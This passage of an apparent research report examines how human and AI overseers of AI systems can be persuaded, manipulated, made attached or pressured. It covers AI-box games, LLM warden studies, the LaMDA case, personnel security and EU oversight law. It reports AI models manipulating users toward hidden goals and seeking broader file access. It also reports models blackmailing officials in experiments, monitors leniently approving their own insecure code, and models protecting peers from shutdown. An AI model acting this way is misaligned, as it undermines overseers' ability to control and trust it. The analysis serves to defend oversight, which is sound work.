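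Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading does little to help if an overseer approves a command that runs immediately and can't be undone. A decision to release a new model takes longer, so some of the effect might fade before anyone acts on it, but the researchers didn't measure how much fades in a day or a week.

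An average shift of 13 points matters most for close decisions. Suppose a safety tester rates the danger of releasing a system on a scale from 0 to 100 and objects to any release she rates above 50. If an AI lowered her rating by 13 points, she would drop her objection to releasing a system she had rated at 60, but not one she had rated at 80.

None of the volunteers had a duty to resist persuasion. Someone who changes their mind about a policy loses nothing, while an overseer who knowingly breaks a rule may lose her job. People can also accept an argument against a rule and still follow the rule, as many prison officers presumably do with rules they find petty. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that AI could mislead an honest overseer into a mistake than that it could make her knowingly defect.

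### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a task closer to an overseer's work, because its questions had right answers. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students and the wrong answer every time for others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

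The table shows how often the AI won that last disagreement. "Feedback" means that students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| The student's position before the last conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
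| Confident and correct, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only about 35 to 60 students. The students in the bottom two rows had first answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Yet without feedback, almost half of them gave up the correct answer on the advice of an AI that had been wrong every time, even though the instructions had warned them that it might not always be correct.

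Even students who noticed the errors couldn't tell why the AI was making them. In the first experiment, they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the AI to argue for wrong answers. Being unable to tell the two apart would be a serious weakness in a safety tester, because an incompetent system and a deceptive one call for different responses.

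Another experiment compared AI advisors with human ones, using online workers who all received feedback. The workers sided with the AI in 90% of the final disagreements if it had been right four times, and in 55% if it had been right only twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore find it especially hard to doubt an AI system when it makes a mistake after months of working well.

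Professional reviewers might do better than these volunteers, who had at most five minutes per conversation and nobody else to consult. But many overseers get little feedback. A programmer usually finds out if the code she approved crashes, but someone who judges a system to be honest may never learn whether she was right. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose for testing reviewers could also provide feedback, if someone tells the reviewers which errors they missed.

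### The AI-box games

None of these experiments asked anyone to break a duty. The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could talk someone into doing so is a role-playing game devised by Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. One player pretends to be an AI confined to a sealed computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in 2002, and both gatekeepers released him, though he had offered one $10 and the other $20 not to.

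According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the rules forbid real bribes and threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to it. The game is therefore about defection rather than trickery. But it is very weak evidence. The players in the most famous games have kept their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Few games have been played, and the players chose to take part. The person playing the AI can also invent facts about the imaginary world, such as a promise that nobody will punish the gatekeeper.

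*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay from an online forum, estimates that the person playing the AI persuades the gatekeeper to release it about half the time. The essay calls this suspicious because real guards rarely release prisoners, however clever, and certainly not within a few hours. It suggests that people who enjoy debating strange arguments make poor gatekeepers, and that prison guards or spies might do better. Readers replied that a guard who opened the gate would almost certainly be caught, and that most prisoners have little to offer in return.

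The essay is right that a few hours of conversation are unlikely to persuade a guard or a spy, but these are odd examples of people who can't be persuaded. Those who defect usually do so after weeks or months of contact. The prisoners Richard Matt and David Sweat spent many months cultivating Joyce Mitchell, who worked at their prison, before they mentioned escaping. A two-hour game leaves no time for favours and affection to build up, so it is weak evidence about an overseer who works with the same AI system every day for a year.

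### Warnings from a third party

A prison officer who is becoming too close to a prisoner may not notice until a colleague points it out. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI system could do the same for someone talking to an AI. Their "warden" read the conversation as it happened and could send the user private warnings, but it couldn't block or change anything.

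The 120 participants each made four decisions with help from an AI assistant: which job candidate, investment and business strategy to choose, and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal. Participants made the choice that the assistant was steering them towards 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it.

The decision about the coding agent is the closest to an overseer's work. The agent was supposed to build a website but had a hidden goal of getting access to the user's whole home folder. The warden reduced its success by 39 percentage points. The reduction was similar for the investment and strategy decisions. For the hiring decision it was only 19 points, which could have been due to chance. The participants were online volunteers, so an engineer protecting her employer's files might be more careful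 even without a warden.

The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. This wasn't always bad, because when an honest coding agent asked for a folder it needed, participants with a warden often offered it particular files instead, as a careful engineer might do anyway.

The warden seems to work even when it is less capable than the system it watches. In simulations where other AI models played the users, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. But the simulated users often behaved differently from real people, so the exact figures may not hold for human users.

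False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday use. Half of the conversations in the user study were manipulative, whereas in most workplaces hardly any would be. In the simulations, the warden issued a little over twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative assistants as about honest ones. If the ratio were exactly two to one and one conversation in 100 were manipulative, only about one high-risk warning in 50 would be correct. Overseers might soon learn to ignore the warnings, as guards at the Y-12 nuclear complex got used to false alarms.

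### Attachment

A warning helps an overseer who wants to make the right decision, but it may do less for one who has grown fond of the AI and doesn't want to restrict it or report its faults. Prison officers sometimes protect prisoners they care about, but nobody seems to have tested whether overseers do the same for AI systems. The existing studies are about ordinary people and chatbots.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled study. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. They assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups were probably due to the chatbot's manner.

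People who talked to a warm version of the chatbot were sadder when their conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale. That sadness grew over the month, while the warm versions lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

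These effects are modest, but some overseers spend hours a day with an AI system. They mostly discuss work, which might protect them. Participants who talked about politics relied on the chatbot less than those who talked about their feelings. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people in which impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user, so the topics may not have caused the dependence. An engineer might still become attached to a coding agent.

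Attachment doesn't have to be harmful. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that people who actively used AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it than a comparison group, but didn't report becoming significantly more dependent on it. Most officers who like a prisoner still search his cell, and someone who likes an AI system can still report its faults.

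Users' attachment to a model can also affect the company that runs it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

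The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who felt no loss had little reason to post, so we can't tell from the posts how common these feelings were. Reactions also varied between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared posts in Japanese and English and found a large contrast, with some groups quickly expressing loss and others quickly turning to protest, irony or humour.

Some users had reasons other than grief for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users also argued that the replacement wasn't good enough and that OpenAI had treated them unreasonably. Those are ordinary complaints from paying customers, and OpenAI might have reversed its decision for commercial reasons even if nobody had loved the model.

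But a company might also want to withdraw a model because it is unsafe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The executives who decide wouldn't need to feel any attachment themselves, because the pressure would come from their customers. Such pressure didn't keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT permanently, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026. At least one member of OpenAI's technical staff had called the model "insufficiently aligned" and written, "I hope it dies soon".

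### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Some spies and leakers defected because they thought their institution was doing wrong. The closest case among AI overseers is that of Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google. In autumn 2021 he began working on LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, which his team was testing to see whether it would produce hate speech and other toxic language. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, this testing convinced him that LaMDA was a person. In one conversation, it had produced statements that it was a person, had rights and was afraid of being turned off.

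Lemoine first made his case inside Google. He said he had reached his conclusion "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist" (Bloomberg News, 2022). He then published conversations with LaMDA and contacted a representative of a committee in the US Congress. Press reports said he had also hired a lawyer for the chatbot. Lemoine later said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google put him on leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the following month.

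Google said that its staff, including ethicists, had reviewed the researcher's evidence that LaMDA was sentient and found that it didn't support his claim. Outside experts overwhelmingly agreed (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). Google also told reporters that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached his conclusion (quoted in International Business Times). So such a conversion was rare, but a company with hundreds of overseers might still expect to employ one person like him.

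Lemoine knowingly shared confidential material while Google still employed him, which makes this a defection, though a fairly mild one. He raised the matter internally first, and he acted under his own name. No report suggests that he falsified his tests or gave LaMDA access to anything. An overseer who secretly helped an AI system would be far more dangerous than one who argued for it in public. Despite his sympathy for LaMDA, Lemoine said publicly after his dismissal that it was biased against some races and religions, and that the people building such systems were blind to the problems they pose (Fortune, 2022).

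### If the overseer is right

Lemoine's critics mostly treated his claim as absurd, but some companies and researchers now take seriously the question of whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2023, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and 18 colleagues found little evidence that existing AI systems were conscious, but no obvious technical barrier to building ones with the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. The next year, Robert Long and other researchers argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that AI companies should start preparing for systems whose interests matter morally.

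Anthropic has done more about model welfare than any other large company. It employs people to work on the subject and interviews models before retiring them. When it retired Claude Opus 3, it set up a blog for the model's writing because the model had asked for an outlet. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic apologises for any unnecessary harm it may be causing Claude, if Claude is the kind of being that can be harmed. An employee there who shared Lemoine's worry would at least have colleagues whose job is to consider it.

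Others think this is a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says there is "zero evidence" that current systems are conscious and warns against building systems that seem conscious. Several American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. People could make a serious mistake either by harming beings that matter or by making sacrifices for software that feels nothing.

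Overseers can't find out whether an AI system is conscious by talking to it. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model could produce moving sentences about fear whether or not it felt any. A model's manner can also affect whether people believe it is conscious. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm version of a chatbot left participants about five points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI really is conscious. All the versions came from the same underlying model, and it is hard to see how a friendlier tone could have made it more conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief, so overseers with long daily contact may be more likely to change their minds than people who try a chatbot once.

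That is a reason to distrust the feeling, but it doesn't prove the belief false. If an AI system can suffer, the people who work with it most closely might be the first to notice, and an institution that dismissed all their reports as manipulation would never find out. Respectable institutions have often denied the suffering of those they profited from, which gives some support to an overseer who dissents.

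Even if an overseer is right about the system's moral status, that wouldn't justify freeing it. Prison officers know that prisoners are people, and they keep the doors locked because some prisoners are dangerous. An AI system could likewise be both conscious and dangerous, and an overseer who secretly removed its restrictions would be risking the safety of people who had no say. She would have a much better case for asking her employer to treat the system well while keeping it under control. But a court has usually convicted prisoners of something, whereas a conscious AI system might be confined only as a precaution, and its overseer would be right to want a good reason for that.

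## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight, and how to apply them

The research on prison corruption applies only partly to AI overseers. A prisoner who wants an officer's help can befriend her for months, remember every favour she does him and have a cousin pay her, while most AI systems can do little of this. The lessons that carry over best are about tired staff and managers who would rather not hear bad news.

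### Guarding a prisoner and overseeing an AI

An AI system is much less likely than a prisoner to gain leverage over the person who guards it, because blackmail depends on memory. Many AI systems start each session with no record of the last one, so they can't return an earlier favour or threaten to reveal it. Some systems keep notes between sessions, but the people who run them can usually read those notes, whereas prison staff have no such access to a prisoner's memories.

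A colleague could still gain leverage over the reviewer, so her own colleagues may be the people in an AI company who most resemble the prisoners Sykes studied. Suppose an engineer wants his AI-written code approved quickly. He does her a few favours, notices that she has stopped reading his changes, and later hints that he might tell her manager.

Companies can also record everything that an overseer and an AI system write to each other, while an officer can promise a prisoner a phone without leaving a trace. Records make bribery riskier. If they raised the chance of detecting a bribe from 5% to 50%, the job rent needed to deter a $5,000 bribe would fall from $95,000 to $5,000. But records deter people only if somebody reads them, and they would miss an outsider who approaches an overseer at home.

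The outsider might also offer far more than $5,000. AI systems seldom have money, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that foreign governments are trying to recruit insiders to get access to American AI technology. If the risk of detection is 50%, deterring a $1 million bribe would take a job rent of $1 million.

Threats from the AI system itself are harder to rule out than payments. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that some models with access to a company's email blackmailed officials in experiments Anthropic published in 2025, although Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

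The risk of attachment carries over to AI oversight better than the risk of blackmail, because contact with an AI system can last as long as contact with a prisoner. An engineer may work with the same assistant every day for years, often with nobody else in the conversation. Because she remembers it, she can become attached to it even if it keeps no memory of her.

A prisoner can influence only the officers he meets, but one AI model may talk to every reviewer in a company. Suppose an argument for breaking a rule would convince one person in 100. A prisoner who tried it on 20 officers would have about an 18% chance of convincing at least one, while a model that tried it on 500 reviewers would have about a 99% chance. But a company is more likely to notice an argument that appears in 500 records than a prison is to notice one that a prisoner makes to officers in private.

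### Pressure from the company

Sykes's guards overlooked small offences partly because their managers wanted quiet blocks. But unlike a prison whose officer lets in a phone, an AI company can earn a great deal when an overseer approves a release. The overseer may own shares, and her manager may have promised customers a date, so she can feel that she should approve the release even if nobody has befriended or deceived her.

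An overseer who plays down a bad test result because her managers want to release on Friday doesn't fit the definition of defection very well, since she may be doing what the institution wants, at least in the short run. The people she fails are mostly outside the institution. Safeguards against corrupt guards generally assume that managers want the guards to do their job. If managers don't want that, closer supervision by them could make things worse.

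In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the company launched the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well, and later concluded that this was "the wrong call". People tend to like flattery, so the fault itself may have produced some of the good responses. The mistake was in how the company weighed the testers' warning.

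Employees have since made more serious complaints. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), citing Axios, reports that staff at both companies accused management of putting the race to win ahead of safety.

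These are accusations by one side, and companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a model's release because of safety concerns. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since a dangerous product can drive customers away. But those losses are uncertain and may come years later, while a delay costs money immediately.

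### Personnel security for AI

Several groups have proposed adapting personnel security, the methods employers use to manage insiders, to AI. Most treat the AI system as the possible traitor. Martin and Mercer divide the methods into "pre-trust" measures such as vetting, "in-trust" measures such as monitoring, and foundations such as governance and culture, and then look for AI equivalents. For example, the documents developers publish about a model could serve as its CV, and a public body could keep something like its criminal record.

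Martin and Mercer also describe how an AI system might influence the people in charge of it. Employees tend to accumulate access over the years, and an AI system could do the same by telling a manager that it can't finish its work without wider permissions. The manager might grant every request because each one seems reasonable, much as an officer can drift into doing larger and larger favours.

US government programmes against insider risk mostly define an insider as a person. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that these programmes may miss AI models, which now run on classified networks. They recommend testing the models in adversarial conditions and monitoring them continuously. The gap is worth closing, but they go too far in calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model has no debts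 or failing marriage, so much of what investigators ask about an employee doesn't apply to it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found a different gap. They drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. The case was meant to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. They compared the case with what NPSA, the British security authority, advises about human insiders.

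Both documents treated sabotage as a central risk. But the safety case left out the risks that the AI system might have a bad influence on employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. It also said little about motivation, because it assumed the agent had bad aims and relied on controls to stop it. Barrett and colleagues separately listed the objection that using the agent might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They rated this as serious and thought more evidence could not resolve it. The case was an unfinished exercise, so it can't show how often real companies overlook these risks, but it does show how easily people who concentrate on the AI system can forget its overseers.

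*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives more attention to employees. It proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies make under laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. The reports cover models that a company uses internally, often before release. Under the proposed standard, companies would describe the means, motive and opportunity for harm, first for the AI system and then for employees.

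For employees, the report would include details of background checks, how many people have each kind of access, and whether sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. It would also say whether staff can confidentially report that someone is targeting them, which could help an overseer who has been offered a bribe or threatened. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give this part of the report to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use the details to find weaknesses.

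The proposal defines an insider threat as an employee or contractor who might misuse, steal or maliciously modify a model. This definition doesn't cover a reviewer who approves a dangerous action because she is tired or her manager is impatient.

Vetting may matter more at AI companies than records of spies suggest. Few known spies took their jobs in order to spy, but *AI Security Priorities* describes infiltrators who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote technical jobs. It recommends vetting similar to a government security clearance. It also cites earlier advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, a measure that works whatever an insider's motive is.

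### Measures for human overseers

The table matches the main causes of defections and lapses to measures that an AI company could take.

| Mechanism | Measure | Evidence that the measure works |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and leverage | Safe disclosure of small lapses | Weak: pilots use a similar scheme, but it excludes deliberate violations |
| Attachment | Reviewers who read records without talking to the system | Weak: a chatbot's manner affects users' feelings, but the experiments didn't involve overseers |
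| Payment | Rotation and an independent second reviewer | Moderate for rotation, from laboratory games; mixed for a second reviewer |
| Grievance | Fair treatment and a proper answer to complaints | Weak: surveys link unfairness to misconduct but don't show that it is the cause |
| Conviction | A channel for concerns about safety or AI welfare | Very weak: a few individual cases |
| Habituation | Limits on workload and planted test cases | Moderate evidence that scrutiny declines, but little that these measures restore it |

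A reviewer who only reads records can see what the AI system did but can't write to it. The system can't answer her objections or adapt its arguments to her, and they have no daily conversations that could make her fond of it. She can also look at its commands and their results before she reads its explanation. But she can't ask it questions. Safety testers have to talk to a system to find its faults, so reviewing only records suits approvals and second opinions better than testing.

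Rotation breaks up relationships between people, but it may not separate a reviewer from the AI system. If the whole company uses one model, her next project will use it too. She will, however, review the work of different engineers, and engineers are the people most likely to trade favours with her. The drawback is that she has to learn the new project before she can judge changes to it.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of harmful requests will get past both. But if the same misleading explanation fools them both every time, they will miss the same 20%, so the second adds nothing. The second reviewer should look at different evidence, such as the results of running the code in isolation. For a decision about a release, the second reviewer should also report to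 someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release.

A limit on workload needs a rule for the requests that exceed it. If those requests wait, engineers will complain, and a manager with a deadline will be tempted to raise the limit. Someone outside the project should therefore set the limit.

Planted test cases show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but they are a poor test of loyalty. A bribed reviewer can catch every planted error and still approve the one change she was paid to ignore.

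With safe disclosure, a reviewer who approved 20 requests without reading them could say so the same afternoon without being punished. Someone else could then read them while there is still time to undo any damage, and a colleague who had noticed would have nothing to threaten her with. The promise not to punish has to cover approvals she knew were careless, because those are the ones she would want to hide. It shouldn't cover taking money or concealing a test result.

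An overseer who thinks an AI system is dangerous or suffering needs to be able to tell someone who doesn't profit from the system. That person should have to reply with reasons by a fixed date, and should be able to take the concern to the board or an outside body. OpenAI's employees could email their managers, so having someone to write to is not enough.

If an overseer's concern is about the system's welfare, the company should also let her give up her approval duties without losing pay. Otherwise its controls depend on someone who believes they are wrong. Answering concerns properly takes time, and many will be mistaken, as Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient probably was. But some may be right, and an overseer who has received a serious answer has less reason to act alone.

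### What the measures could cost

A hypothetical company has ten reviewers who check 1,200 requests a day from AI agents. Each reviewer gets 120 requests and can read carefully for four hours a day, which allows two minutes per request. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and each minute of reading halves the chance of missing the harm. The reviewers therefore miss a quarter of the harmful requests, or 60 in a year of 200 working days.

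The company limits each reviewer to 80 requests a day, so she has three minutes for each. A second reviewer, chosen at random, reads the records of the riskiest tenth of requests without talking to the agent. The company plants one test case for every 50 requests. It moves reviewers to a new project every six months and gives them a week to learn it. It also employs one person half-time to prepare the test cases and another half-time to receive disclosures and concerns. Each full-time employee costs $150,000 a year.

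| Measure | Extra full-time staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 80 requests a day | 5.0 | $750,000 |
| Second reviewer for the riskiest tenth | 1.5 | $225,000 |
| Planted test cases | 0.8 | $120,000 |
| Rotation | 0.9 | $135,000 |
| Disclosures and concerns | 0.5 | $75,000 |
| Total | 8.7 | $1,305,000 |

The measures nearly double the $1.5 million the company was already spending on reviewers. The extra minute of reading halves harmful approvals, from 60 to 30 a year. If the riskiest tenth of requests contains half of the harmful ones, the second reviewer reduces the total to about 17. If she makes many of the same mistakes as the first reviewer and catches only half of what the first missed, the total falls only to about 22.

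The company therefore pays between $30,000 and $35,000 for each harmful approval it prevents. That would be a waste of money if a typical harmful approval caused damage that took an afternoon to repair, but cheap if it exposed customers' records. The calculation excludes any benefit from rotation, planted cases or the person who hears concerns, because nobody knows how much harm they would prevent.

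The planted cases would give each reviewer about 32 tests a month. If she caught 28 of them, her true success rate could plausibly be between 71% and 96%. A manager who ranked reviewers on one month's results would largely be rewarding luck, and might discourage reviewers from disclosing their lapses. The results are more useful for judging whether the whole team has too much to do.

The company could save most of the money by changing what needs approval. If the agents did half of their work on copies of files, where mistakes are easy to undo, reviewers could stop checking that half. With every other measure in place, the company would then need slightly fewer than ten reviewers, plus the two half-time employees. Building this safe workspace costs money too, but probably less over several years than hiring eight more people.

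### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias.

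These duties don't apply yet. Amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. An agent that writes ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk, so many of the overseers who face the most approval requests may have no protection under Article 14.

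The article does contain a two-person rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken identification can do great harm in those fields, so the exception removes the second check in some of the cases where it would help most.

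Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, and knowing about automation bias doesn't give a tired reviewer more time. Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer has a stop button and has attended a course, but finding out whether she would press the button takes something like planted test cases.

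### AI monitors as gatekeepers

A company could avoid tired reviewers by having AI systems do the checking, which is already normal to some extent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used published documents to infer a plausible arrangement at a leading AI company, in which AI monitors read the agents' work first, software filters and summarises what they flag, and people audit a limited number of cases.

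AI monitors don't get bored, and nobody can blackmail them over their private lives. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated reviewer did far better than the human testers. A company can also run the same test on a monitor thousands of times, which no human reviewer would tolerate.

But AI monitors can be lenient too, especially towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct if they had just taken it themselves than if the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one test, the models had written insecure code after following instructions planted in the files. A monitor was five times as likely to approve this code when judging its own work in the same conversation.

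The bias also made models worse at telling good code from bad. When a model rated its code in a new conversation, it gave a working solution a higher score than a faulty one about 99% of the time. When it wrote and rated the code in a single response, the figure fell to about 89%. Simply telling a model it had written the code had little effect, and the bias was much weaker when the code came from another model or a person.

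The remedy is fairly easy to apply, since a company can start a new conversation for each check. It should also test monitors under the conditions in which they will work. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a self-checking model on fixed examples written by others will overestimate its reliability. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report what share of known bad behaviour their monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. It would make sense to report the same figures for human reviewers.

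Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, much as employees notice odd behaviour in their colleagues. This should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still share some. Using different vendors may not prevent every kind of leniency, because research in 2026 found that AI models may protect other models from being shut down. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found that they protected human colleagues from dismissal to a similar extent.

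Some people remain gatekeepers even when monitors replace reviewers. Someone has to choose the monitor, set the risk threshold at which it blocks an action, and decide what to do about the alerts. Suppose a monitor blocks 200 harmless actions a week and the engineers complain about the delays. The person who raises the threshold to satisfy them is approving thousands of future actions at once, without seeing any.
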